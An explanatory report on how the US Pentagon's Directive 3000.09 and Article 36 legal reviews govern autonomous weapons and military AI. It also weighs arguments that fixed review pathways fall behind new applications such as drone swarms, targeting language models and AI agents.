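# Updating the Oversight of Military AI as Capabilities Change

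## How military AI is reviewed before use

Before troops use a new weapon, engineers test how it performs and where it fails, lawyers examine whether troops could use it lawfully, and officials decide whether to develop it and whether to release it to units. A system's review pathway is the fixed sequence of checks and approvals it must pass before use. Weapons that contain AI go through the same pathway as other equipment, and the United States has added steps for weapons that can choose their own targets.

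Those extra steps come from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and released a revised version in January 2023. No other country had adopted such a formal policy before 2012, according to Gregory Allen's 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No replacement had been made public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest known version.

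### The basic terms

The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who chooses the target. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for engagement, and engaging means using force against it.

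The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, has an autonomous mode in which it circles an area for up to nine hours until it detects radar emissions that match an onboard library of enemy radars, then homes in on the source and attacks it. A person decides where and when to launch the drone, but not which radar it attacks. The Harpy is decades old, and CSIS points out that a weapon of this sort can run on traditional software without any machine learning. "Autonomous" in the directive thus describes what a weapon can do without an operator, and some autonomous weapons contain nothing an engineer would now call AI.

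A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 were semi-autonomous loitering munitions, small drones that can circle above an area and then dive into a target. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), operators largely piloted them and gave up control only at the final dive, when onboard guidance could pursue the chosen target even if the data link failed.

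Semi-autonomous weapons may, by themselves, search for potential targets, track and identify them, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. The operator must still decide what to attack. The operator may choose a group of targets, and the 2023 revision added a definition to keep this permission narrow. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. In the line-by-line commentary *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), the official who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, called this the most significant clarification in the new text.

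Operator-supervised autonomous weapons select and engage targets by themselves while an operator watches and can stop them before they do unacceptable damage. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air-defence systems have automated modes for salvos that arrive faster than a crew can handle, as the news site Breaking Defense explained in 2023.

Much military AI is not a weapon. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report by NOTUS, gives the example of language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which can sift large volumes of data and point troops towards likely targets. This use drew scrutiny during the war in Iran. An AI agent goes further by planning and carrying out a series of steps towards a goal with little human direction. The company Scale AI has described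 agents that would process incoming data, work out possible operations and propose courses of action to a commander. It calls this "agentic warfare". Just Security finds it unclear where such agents would fall under the Pentagon's definitions.

### The legal weapons review

A legal weapons review is a state's check that it can use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the treaty's more than 170 parties to conduct these reviews. When a party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether the protocol, or any other international law that binds it, would prohibit the use of that weapon in some or all circumstances. For example, a reviewer would examine whether troops can direct the weapon at a specific military objective, because the protocol forbids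 attacks with weapons that troops cannot direct in this way.

Article 36 lets each state decide how to conduct its reviews. It does not name a reviewing body, prescribe tests or require governments to publish their findings. A state can therefore comply by running months of trials or by relying on a manufacturer's data sheet and a lawyer's memo.

The United Kingdom and Australia are parties to the protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it, and the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy instead. Directive 3000.09 requires the military departments to ensure that lawyers review each planned acquisition or modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The lawyers must address all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. In practice, American weapons get much the same legal review as Article 36 would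 require, but the Pentagon can change its policy on its own, which it could not do with a treaty.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design through to use, whether or not the force is lethal. It does not apply to:

- cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles
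- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The directive therefore does not cover a surveillance drone without weapons or, on a plain reading, a decision-support program that is separate from any weapon. The 2012 version also excluded cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that several other policies already governed them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

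The directive also mostly excludes research. Horowitz said that it does not cover the science and technology stage, which Breaking Defense described as laboratory work, pre-prototypes and field experiments. In 2023, some of the most advanced American projects were still at that stage, including the Navy's Sea Hunter uncrewed ship.

### Human judgment and the "loop"

The directive's central design rule is that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

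Judgment, in the directive's sense, covers broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of the US Congress, distinguishes it from manual control of the weapon. An officer who launches a Harpy exercises this judgment by concluding that enemy radars are operating in the area, that the danger to civilians nearby is acceptable and that the search should end after an hour.

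American officials left the word "appropriate" open on purpose. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates, according to Just Security. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the government rejected any "fixed, one-size-fits-all level" and added that the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. For example, a ship's crew under missile attack on the open sea has seconds to act and few civilians to worry about, and a rule strict enough for a strike in a city would leave that crew defenceless.

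Allies use similar wording. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Soon after the revised directive's release, Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it did not resolve the ambiguity around key terms. "Appropriate" allows flexibility, but it means little until officials apply it to a particular weapon, so the standard is only as demanding as the officials who carry out the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon had declined to discuss which weapons they had reviewed.

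The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive also does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", the usual shorthand for a person who must approve every attack.

People inside the armed forces have often believed that Pentagon policy requires a human in the loop. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS replied that no Pentagon policy contained such a rule, and that Pelini thought the policy prohibited applications that it actually exempted from extra review. The misunderstanding has continued since the directive was revised. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that the directive maintains that a human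 operator "has always been in the loop". The directive requires a person's judgment over the use of force, but allows that person to exercise it before launch.

### The tests

Every weapon within the directive's scope must go through test and evaluation, whatever route the Pentagon uses to buy it. Engineers first verify that the hardware and software meet their specification and validate that they suit their purpose. Developmental tests then examine the design, and operational tests examine the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The programme must also run repeated cyber tests and analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed into the system. If the weapon contains AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data.

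Testing, together with training and doctrine, has to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will behave as its commander intends. The weapon must complete its attack within a set time and area, or else break off or get further input from the operator. Scharre reads this as banning the fielding of autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography. The 2012 version limited only the time.

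The earlier text required these measures to "ensure" the result, while the new text requires them to provide "sufficient confidence" in it. Scharre calls the new wording softer. It is also more realistic, since no finite set of trials can guarantee how complex software will act in every battle. The directive also allows for some failures, requiring a programme to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It gives no figure for an acceptable level. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and the strictness of the tests depends largely on where those are set.

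### The senior review

Certain autonomous weapons also need a senior review, in which top Pentagon officials must approve the weapon before work can go on. The directive exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)
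- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by engaging only materiel
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023, and it may be wider than it looks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot of vagueness" in the rule and that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" the drone. The article also noted that enemy tanks count as materiel, even though they usually have people inside.

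Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and the ordinary approvals for buying equipment. Acquisition rules must also require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, both before formal development and before fielding. Scharre compares this requirement to a box on a form. Before 2023 there was no such requirement, so a weapon could move through the acquisition system without anyone having to consider whether it needed the senior review.

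All other autonomous weapons need approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide both times. The third approving official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. Formal development starts at a decision called Milestone B in the largest programmes and after the preliminary design review in others. Fielding means making a weapon, even a prototype, available for troops to use in operations.

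At each stage the three officials must verify seven points, which overlap only in part.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations of the controls, doctrine and training show that they can exercise it |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the commander's intended limits | No separate point |
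| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned use account for it | No separate point |
| Safety and security | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures | Protections are in place, along with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
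| Operators' understanding | No separate point | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls (two points) |
| Pentagon AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the legal review |

Officials thus assess designs and plans in the first review and evidence in the second. Limits on time and area and the risk to non-targets are separate points only in the first review, so officials have to assess both from the test results in the second, before fielding.

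An Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the approving officials. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the Pentagon's general counsel, its chief AI officer, its director of operational testing and the Joint Staff. A military service can ask the group whether a weapon needs the senior review and which problems are likely to come up. The group makes no decisions, and the service that wants the weapon submits the request itself. Scharre thinks the group fixes a practical fault in the 2012 directive, which set out a review without making clear how to start one. The fault may have mattered little at first, since a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review.

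### The waiver

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the three under secretaries, or the Vice Chairman, can request a waiver. The 2012 text joined the list of requesting officials with "and", while the 2023 text uses "or", and Scharre infers from this change that one official can now ask without the agreement of the others. The directive does not define urgent need, set an end date for waivers or require a senior review once the urgency has passed. Human Rights Watch listed keeping the waiver among the shortcomings of the 2023 text. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

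The waiver covers only the directive's provisions on senior review. The testing rules and the duty to conduct a legal review are in other parts of the text, which the waiver clause does not mention, so a weapon with a waiver still needs both. But three senior officials who do not run the programme no longer have to verify that the work is complete and good enough.

### One munition on the pathway

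Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition to destroy mobile air-defence launchers. In its first mode, an operator picks a launcher on a screen and the munition dives at it. In its second mode, used when jamming cuts the radio link, the munition searches a marked area for up to an hour and attacks any launcher its software recognises.

The contractor begins with prototypes on a test range. The directive requires no senior approval at this stage, but it does require the Army to support only systems that are technically feasible and lawful. The Army can also end the project by withdrawing its money.

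Before formal development, the programme office has to classify the munition. The first mode is semi-autonomous, but the second is autonomous because "any launcher" is a class of target and no operator has selected a specific group. One autonomous mode is enough to require senior review, and no exemption covers a weapon that goes out to attack with explosives. If the office is unsure, the Army can consult the working group. It could also delete the second mode, and the munition would then no longer need senior review. If the office wrongly claimed an exemption, it would have to put its reasons in writing, where a later reader could find the error.

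Army lawyers now conduct a preliminary legal review in coordination with the Pentagon's general counsel. They might object that the software cannot tell a launcher from a civilian lorry of similar shape. If the Army can answer such objections, it sends its request to the Under Secretary for Policy. The directive requires all three officials to approve, so any one of them can stop the munition. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, for instance, might refuse because the test plan includes no decoys.

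After approval, development goes ahead and more extensive testing begins. Suppose that in one trial the testers jam satellite navigation, and the munition drifts two kilometres outside its area before it attacks. It has failed the requirement to stay within the commander's limits or break off the attack, so the Army must fix the fault or give up the autonomous mode. If the Pentagon's director of operational testing oversees the programme, the director must also approve the operational test plan and can reject one that avoids conditions such as jamming.

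The lawyers then complete their review based on the finished weapon, and the Army applies for approval a second time, because permission to develop the munition does not include permission to field it. The policy under secretary and the Vice Chairman review it again, and the acquisition under secretary reviews it for the first time. Any of them may refuse, for example because operators in the trials misread which mode was active.

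After the munition is fielded, commanders decide whether to use it. They must follow the law of war and use the munition only as officials approved it. A commander who thinks a marked area holds too many civilian vehicles can decide not to launch. If the Army later wants the munition to attack supply trucks as well, the change in targets may be large enough to require another senior review.

A war could make this review much shorter. If enemy launchers were shooting down American aircraft while the munition was awaiting its second approval, the Vice Chairman could ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver without consulting the two under secretaries, who would then have no chance to refuse. The munition would still need testing and legal review, and a commander in the field would still decide whether to launch it.

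## The argument that a fixed review pathway falls behind

A loitering munition that hunts air-defence launchers fits Directive 3000.09 well. It is plainly a weapon, and a programme office can work out which of its modes need the senior review. Critics of fixed pathways worry about AI that fits less well, and about how much of it armed forces will be using before anyone rewrites the rules. In full, their argument has four premises:

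1. A pathway's triggers, the conditions that send an application to a particular review, describe the kinds of system that people knew when they wrote the rules.
2. New applications arise outside those kinds, or change after approval.
3. The mismatch does harm, either by letting risky uses through or by delaying safe and useful ones.
4. Revision can reduce the mismatch at an acceptable cost.

Therefore armed forces should revise the pathway as capabilities change.

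The conclusion leaves open whether the new rules should be stricter or looser, so people who want opposite things from the Pentagon can accept it.

### Where the argument comes from

The general idea is older than military AI. Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980) described a "dilemma of control" that affects every kind of technology. While a technology is new, people can still change its course, but they know too little about the harm it will do to justify trying. Later they can see the harm, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge called this later condition entrenchment.

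Suppose a military staff adopts a new targeting program. While it is a prototype, officers can only guess how it will go wrong. Five years later they know its faults, but they have also trained on it, connected other software to it and lost the habit of working without it. Withdrawing it in the middle of a war might then do more damage than its faults.

Collingridge put little faith in forecasting. He preferred decisions that people can correct, where mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to remedy, and alternatives remain available. This is a reason to write rules for a review pathway that officials can easily change. But checks before a weapon is used still matter, however easy the rules are to correct, because no one can undo a strike on the wrong building.

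Genus and Stirling identify two further obstacles that later writers on Collingridge often omit. Competition, including between states, makes correction harder because rivals race to improve one technology and stop considering others. Dogmatism among experts has a similar effect, and it flourishes where outsiders cannot examine decisions. Armed forces are exposed to both because they prepare to fight rivals and keep much of their testing secret.

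The dilemma is harder for people who write the rules than for people who review a single weapon. Testers can learn a great deal about one munition before troops receive it, but rule writers drafting a trigger have to describe applications that nobody has built.

Writers on law and technology call a related idea the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) had attributed the gap to faster technological development, frequent deadlock in legislatures, increasingly rigid regulation and slow courts. As a result, obsolete rules governed some problems, and others had no meaningful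 oversight.

That chapter appears in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). Andrew Askland's introduction to the collection explains how rules become outdated. Drafters often regulate a "snapshot of a technology", and the technology then changes in ways that no longer fit the rule's concepts. In an example Askland takes from Marchant's chapter, the US Congress tied pollution-control requirements to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Once the agency did so, the requirements as written would make no sense. Marchant's suggested remedies include compulsory periodic reviews, rules that state principles instead of detailed prescriptions, and sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless renewed.

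Only half of Marchant's diagnosis fits Directive 3000.09. The technology is moving fast, but the directive is internal policy that the Pentagon can reissue without a vote in Congress or a court ruling. Even so, the Pentagon left the text largely unchanged for a decade. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022) reports that a 2017 update hardly changed the language, and that the 2022 re-examination came about partly because Pentagon directives need one every ten years. The delay therefore owed more to administrative routine than to any legal obstacle. International talks are a better match for Marchant's slow institutions. According to Just Security, governments took up lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2013 and were still discussing how to define them in 2025.

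### Whether the triggers describe only familiar systems

Parts of Directive 3000.09 do amount to a list of systems its drafters knew about. They excluded some by type, such as mines and unarmed platforms, and exempted certain defensive weapons from senior review based on what those weapons protect. In 2023 the drafters had to add an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, the kind of fix one would expect if the criteria that trigger review become outdated. Just Security anticipates a more awkward case, in which the autonomy lies in a network of connected platforms and no single weapon is the obvious thing to review.

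The directive's central definition has held up much better because it describes a function, selecting and engaging targets without further intervention by an operator, and names no technology. The 2023 revision kept the 2012 definition but, as Human Rights Watch pointed out, removed the word "human" before "operator". The same wording covers both the decades-old Harpy and a new drone that recognises vehicles using machine learning.

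Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 update of the directive, told NOTUS in June 2026 that the Pentagon had drafted the current version to be adaptable to new technologies. Before the revision, he had said that the directive's "fundamental approach" was still sound. When the new text was released, he called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. Horowitz was defending his own work, but the directive's definition stayed almost the same through a decade of rapid change in AI, which is good evidence that rules written by function can outlast a technology.

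The functional definition works as long as the weapon itself selects the target, but it can miss cases where separate software takes over that function. If the software proposes a target and an operator approves it within seconds, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous, however little thought the operator gave to the choice. The claim that triggers describe only familiar systems is therefore largely wrong about the core definition, though it is right about the exemptions and about the policy's limitation to "weapon systems."

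Writing every rule by function would also have a drawback. Askland observes that law must be predictable as well as broadly applicable. A programme manager can quickly check whether a munition is wire-guided, but may need a lawyer and a long discussion to decide whether software "selects" a target.

### New uses and the law that already applies

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that with AI "you're going to create a policy" and find it outdated six months later because of innovation. He gave no example, and six months is hard to reconcile with a definition that has lasted since 2012. The estimate is more believable for detailed rules, such as instructions for testing one type of model, than for definitions or principles.

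An application can also change category while its hardware and software stay the same. According to Just Security, some weapons can technically operate autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy keep an operator in charge of the decision. A new order could change what such a weapon does in battle.

Many soldiers and lawyers would answer that the most important rules apply to every tool. The Department of Defense requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to take appropriate care and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. A defence official told NOTUS that the operator and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for whether troops use an AI tool lawfully. A commander who deliberately attacks civilians breaks the same law whether they do it with the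 help of new software or with artillery.

This is a good answer to the claim that new AI operates in a legal vacuum, but a weaker defence of a fixed pathway, because a legal duty does not give the commander the information needed to fulfil it. To judge whether an attack is lawful, a commander may need to know how often the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. Nobody can measure that error rate in a command post during a battle, though testers can measure it beforehand if something triggers a review. Commanders are also held responsible mostly after an attack, when investigators ask who gave the order and it is too late to save anyone killed by mistake.

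Under the directive, an autonomous weapon goes back to senior review if the weapon changes enough after approval. The premise is therefore weaker for autonomous weapons than for software that the directive does not cover.

### How much harm the mismatch does

The argument is weakest in its evidence of harm, largely because the Pentagon will not discuss its reviews of particular weapons, as DefenseScoop found in 2023. Outsiders therefore cannot count the dangerous weapons that reviewers stopped or missed, or the useful ones they delayed.

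Early in the war in Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that had been labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS reported that the strike brought scrutiny to the use of language models in identifying targets, but did not say that a model had chosen the school. Outdated records can mislead human analysts too. The strike would support the argument only if the software had contributed to the error and a review would have made someone check the age of the data.

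According to FedScoop, Horowitz confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had yet triggered the directive's complete review process, so the senior review had not directly delayed any weapon in its first decade.

The review process may still have discouraged people. CSIS calls it "incredibly rigorous", and a manager with a deadline might well remove an autonomous mode to avoid two rounds of approval. Others may have dropped ideas because they wrongly thought the policy forbade them. Officials, think-tank researchers and world leaders often cite an American policy requirement that does not exist, according to War on the Rocks.

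Such confusion, rather than the fixed review pathway, may explain some of the harm. If a colonel drops a useful design because of a rule that does not exist, better training in the existing rules might prevent the loss, but new triggers would not.

Dangerous uses that escape review are a reason to widen the triggers, while needless delay is a reason to narrow them or shorten the steps. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the current rewrite, President Trump blamed "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary about the danger of accidents. Trump and Gallego could agree that badly fitting rules do harm but still draft incompatible replacements.

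### What revision costs

The 2023 update is the best evidence that the Pentagon can improve the pathway with little effort. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that clarifications, a flow chart and the new working group had turned an "amorphous" process into a procedure that people could follow, without any major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The update also gave duties to offices that had not existed in 2012, such as the chief AI officer's. These sensible repairs took little effort partly because they left the pathway's structure unchanged. A rewrite that brought new classes of software under review would need more testers, more training and probably much more argument.

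Frequent revision also has drawbacks. People inside the Pentagon misunderstood the directive even after its wording had barely changed for ten years, and they are unlikely to do better if it changes every year. Weapons also take years to develop, so a team could design its tests under one version of the rules, run them under the next and apply for permission to field the weapon under a third. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by letting projects already under way finish under the old rules, but it would then be applying outdated rules to some of its newest weapons.

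Gallego worries that officials will use a revision to remove safeguards. In his letter, he asked what would protect troops and civilians if the new text sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He also warned that if an American autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might restrict or withdraw the use of its bases or airspace. An adversary would therefore have a reason to cause such an incident deliberately by manipulating a weapon, which would be easier if the Pentagon had rushed to test and field it.

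The senator objects to haste but does not argue for leaving the rules as they are. Several of his questions concern AI systems that recommend targets, which suggests he wants oversight to extend further than the directive does now. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he had set a 26 June deadline for answers. He had not heard back when NOTUS interviewed him the week after he sent the letter.

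Horowitz is less concerned about a rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He is partly right, since troops have good reason to reject a drone that might turn on them, and a commander gains nothing from a missile that hits the wrong target. But self-interest is a better safeguard against friendly fire than against harm to people on the other side of the front. A unit will notice at once if a weapon fires on the unit's own vehicles, but it may never learn that a building it destroyed from forty kilometres away was full of civilians.

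Revision may also be too slow to help. If every policy is outdated after six months, as Rounds forecast, a text that officials update once a year will be out of date half the time, and rewriting it may achieve little. He concluded that "you just have to try to keep up as best you can". A more promising response is to put the parts that age fastest where officials can change them quickly. The 2023 directive already allows for some of this by having the Under Secretary for Policy issue guidance on carrying it out, and review that guidance as technology and military needs change. Test methods and worked examples could go in the guidance, while the definitions and the duty to exercise judgment stay in a text that changes rarely. The drawback is that one office could then weaken safeguards as quickly as it could strengthen them.

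### Three different complaints

People who call the Pentagon's rules outdated may mean that the principles are out of date, that the triggers for review are out of date, or that the procedure is too slow. Each claim could be true without the others, and different evidence is relevant to each.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The principles are out of date | Trials in which trained commanders cannot foresee what a tested system will do after launch | New cases that officials can settle by applying the existing standard |
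| The triggers are out of date | Offices that classify the same application differently, or dangerous applications that no trigger catches | Offices that agree, with the dangerous applications all reaching a demanding review |
| The procedure is too slow | Dated records of finished work waiting for a decision | Records in which most of the time goes on necessary tests, or on funding and contracts outside the review |

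Of these arguments, the claim that the principles are out of date is the weakest. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, told NOTUS that current law was not keeping up with AI. Yet the Senate defence bill that contains some of her proposals would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the directive also uses. Horowitz, too, wants Congress to write the central role of human judgment into law. Both regard the principle as sound and want to give it more force. Human Rights Watch is more critical, but it says the 2023 directive shares its broad scope and other shortcomings with its predecessor, so it is not arguing that technology has overtaken a rule that was once adequate.

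New technology could still make the standard of human judgment outdated. The standard depends on a commander understanding roughly what a weapon will do after launch. If a system were too unpredictable for even a well-trained commander to form a reliable expectation of what it would do, the commander would have little basis for judgment.

The complaint about triggers has better support. Just Security argues that the directive needs tighter definitions but no wholesale overhaul. A single puzzling application, such as an AI agent, does not prove much, since officials can settle it with a page of guidance. A fairer test would be to give several programme offices the same descriptions of, say, twenty recent applications and ask which review each application needs. If the offices often disagreed, the wording would be unclear. If they agreed that a plainly dangerous application needed no special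 review, the wording would be clear but the coverage too narrow.

The loudest complaints are about slowness, and much of the recent evidence comes from counter-drone weapons. In October 2026 a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The following month, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described a memo meant to reform "historically lengthy approval processes" for buying and fielding these weapons.

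Those approvals include far more than the ones Directive 3000.09 requires. Many counter-drone weapons would not need the senior review, because an operator either selects the target or supervises a weapon that defends a base or vehicle against incoming drones. If such weapons reach troops late, the cause is probably ordinary purchasing, testing or funding, and a new definition of autonomy would not bring them sooner.

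A long review may be justified if the time goes to testing, such as flying a munition against decoys, which may save lives. The time a finished report spends waiting for a signature has no such benefit. The Pentagon could shorten that wait without testing less by hiring staff or setting deadlines for decisions. But faster decisions would not help with applications that don't trigger a review, and broadening the triggers would give the same reviewers more work and could lengthen the queue.

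## Applications that the present definitions miss or leave unclear

Five applications are hard to classify under Directive 3000.09. Each raises the questions of whether top officials must approve it in a senior review and whether lawyers must review it as a weapon. The answers can differ because the directive also requires legal review of semi-autonomous weapons, and Article 36 covers any new "means or method of warfare".

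| Application | Senior review | Legal weapons review |
|---|---|---|
| A swarm sent against one tank formation, which scatters | Needed if the swarm may hunt for tanks by type; not needed if it must follow the original tanks, ask an operator or break off | Required |
| A drone that could attack alone, but that policy restricts to operator approval | Probably not needed while nobody intends to use it autonomously | Required |
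| Orchestration software that assigns targets to many drones | Not needed if a person selects the targets; unclear if nobody does | Required for the drones, unclear for the software |
| A language model that proposes targets for a person to approve | Not needed | Not required by the directive; arguable under Article 36 |
| An AI agent that carries out a cyber operation | Not needed | Depends on whether the agent counts as a weapon |

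### A swarm whose target scatters

Noah Tan describes a case in Just Security in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier. An operator has chosen a specific target group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous at launch. By the time it arrives, the tanks have split up to seek cover. Tan asks whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

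A tank driving cross-country at 30 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in twenty minutes, so the vehicles could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. That circle could also contain other tanks the operator never saw.

The classification depends on what the drones can recognise. If a reconnaissance aircraft has tracked each tank since the operator chose the formation, the swarm can attack those tanks wherever they have gone. If the drones recognise only a model of tank, they will attack any tank of that model they find. Under the directive, a model does not count as a specific target group, so the swarm would be selecting its own targets. That would make it an autonomous weapon, and no exemption covers autonomous weapons sent to destroy tanks.

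Tan does not discuss the directive's rule that a weapon must break off an attack or consult its operator if it cannot complete the attack as intended. This rule also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, so it settles part of the problem. A swarm that reports the dispersal and waits for a new choice of targets would comply and remain semi-autonomous. Jamming could prevent this by cutting the link to the operator. The designers would then have to either let the swarm abandon the attack or submit the swarm for senior review and let it search for targets by type.

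A programme office that wanted to avoid the review could also cite the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. It includes homing munitions that lock on to a target after launch, if troops follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view. The office could argue that a search area drawn around the formation serves the same purpose. This is plausible for a missile that flies for thirty seconds over open desert, but much less so for a swarm that flies for twenty minutes and searches 300 square kilometres. But the directive doesn't limit the delay before lock-on or the size of the search area, so two offices could classify the same swarm differently in good faith.

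Tan wants the Pentagon to explain how tightly bounded a target group must be. That would take a page of guidance stating how long a selection remains valid after the group disperses and how the software must establish that a vehicle belonged to the group.

Lawyers must review the swarm under either classification. Tan also points out that if the drones attack scattered tanks in a way that breaks the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. A better definition would not solve this legal problem. But senior reviewers must verify that the design keeps attacks within the commander's intentions, so they could at least ask before development what the swarm will do when its target disperses.

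### A drone held back only by policy

Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones. With the company's Lattice software, they can recognise and track targets and coordinate their attacks. Tan reports that the Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, and that Anduril has marketed it as supervised by an operator who can intervene. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must make the final decision to attack or abort. Troops therefore reportedly use a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

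The two main definitions in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets without further intervention, and semi-autonomous if it "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can select and attack targets on its own, but whose owner intends it to attack only targets an operator has selected, fits both definitions.

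The provisions on senior review depend more on intention. They exempt semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". If policy allows a drone to attack only with an operator's approval, it therefore probably needs no senior review, though it still needs legal review.

It is reasonable to consider intention because a software update could let many camera-guided drones attack by themselves, and a test based only on capability might cover weapons that nobody plans to use this way. But intentions can change within a day, especially when jamming starts to defeat drones that need a link. The directive makes combatant commanders, who direct American operations, responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exemptions without approval, but these commanders would also have the most to gain from lifting the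 restriction.

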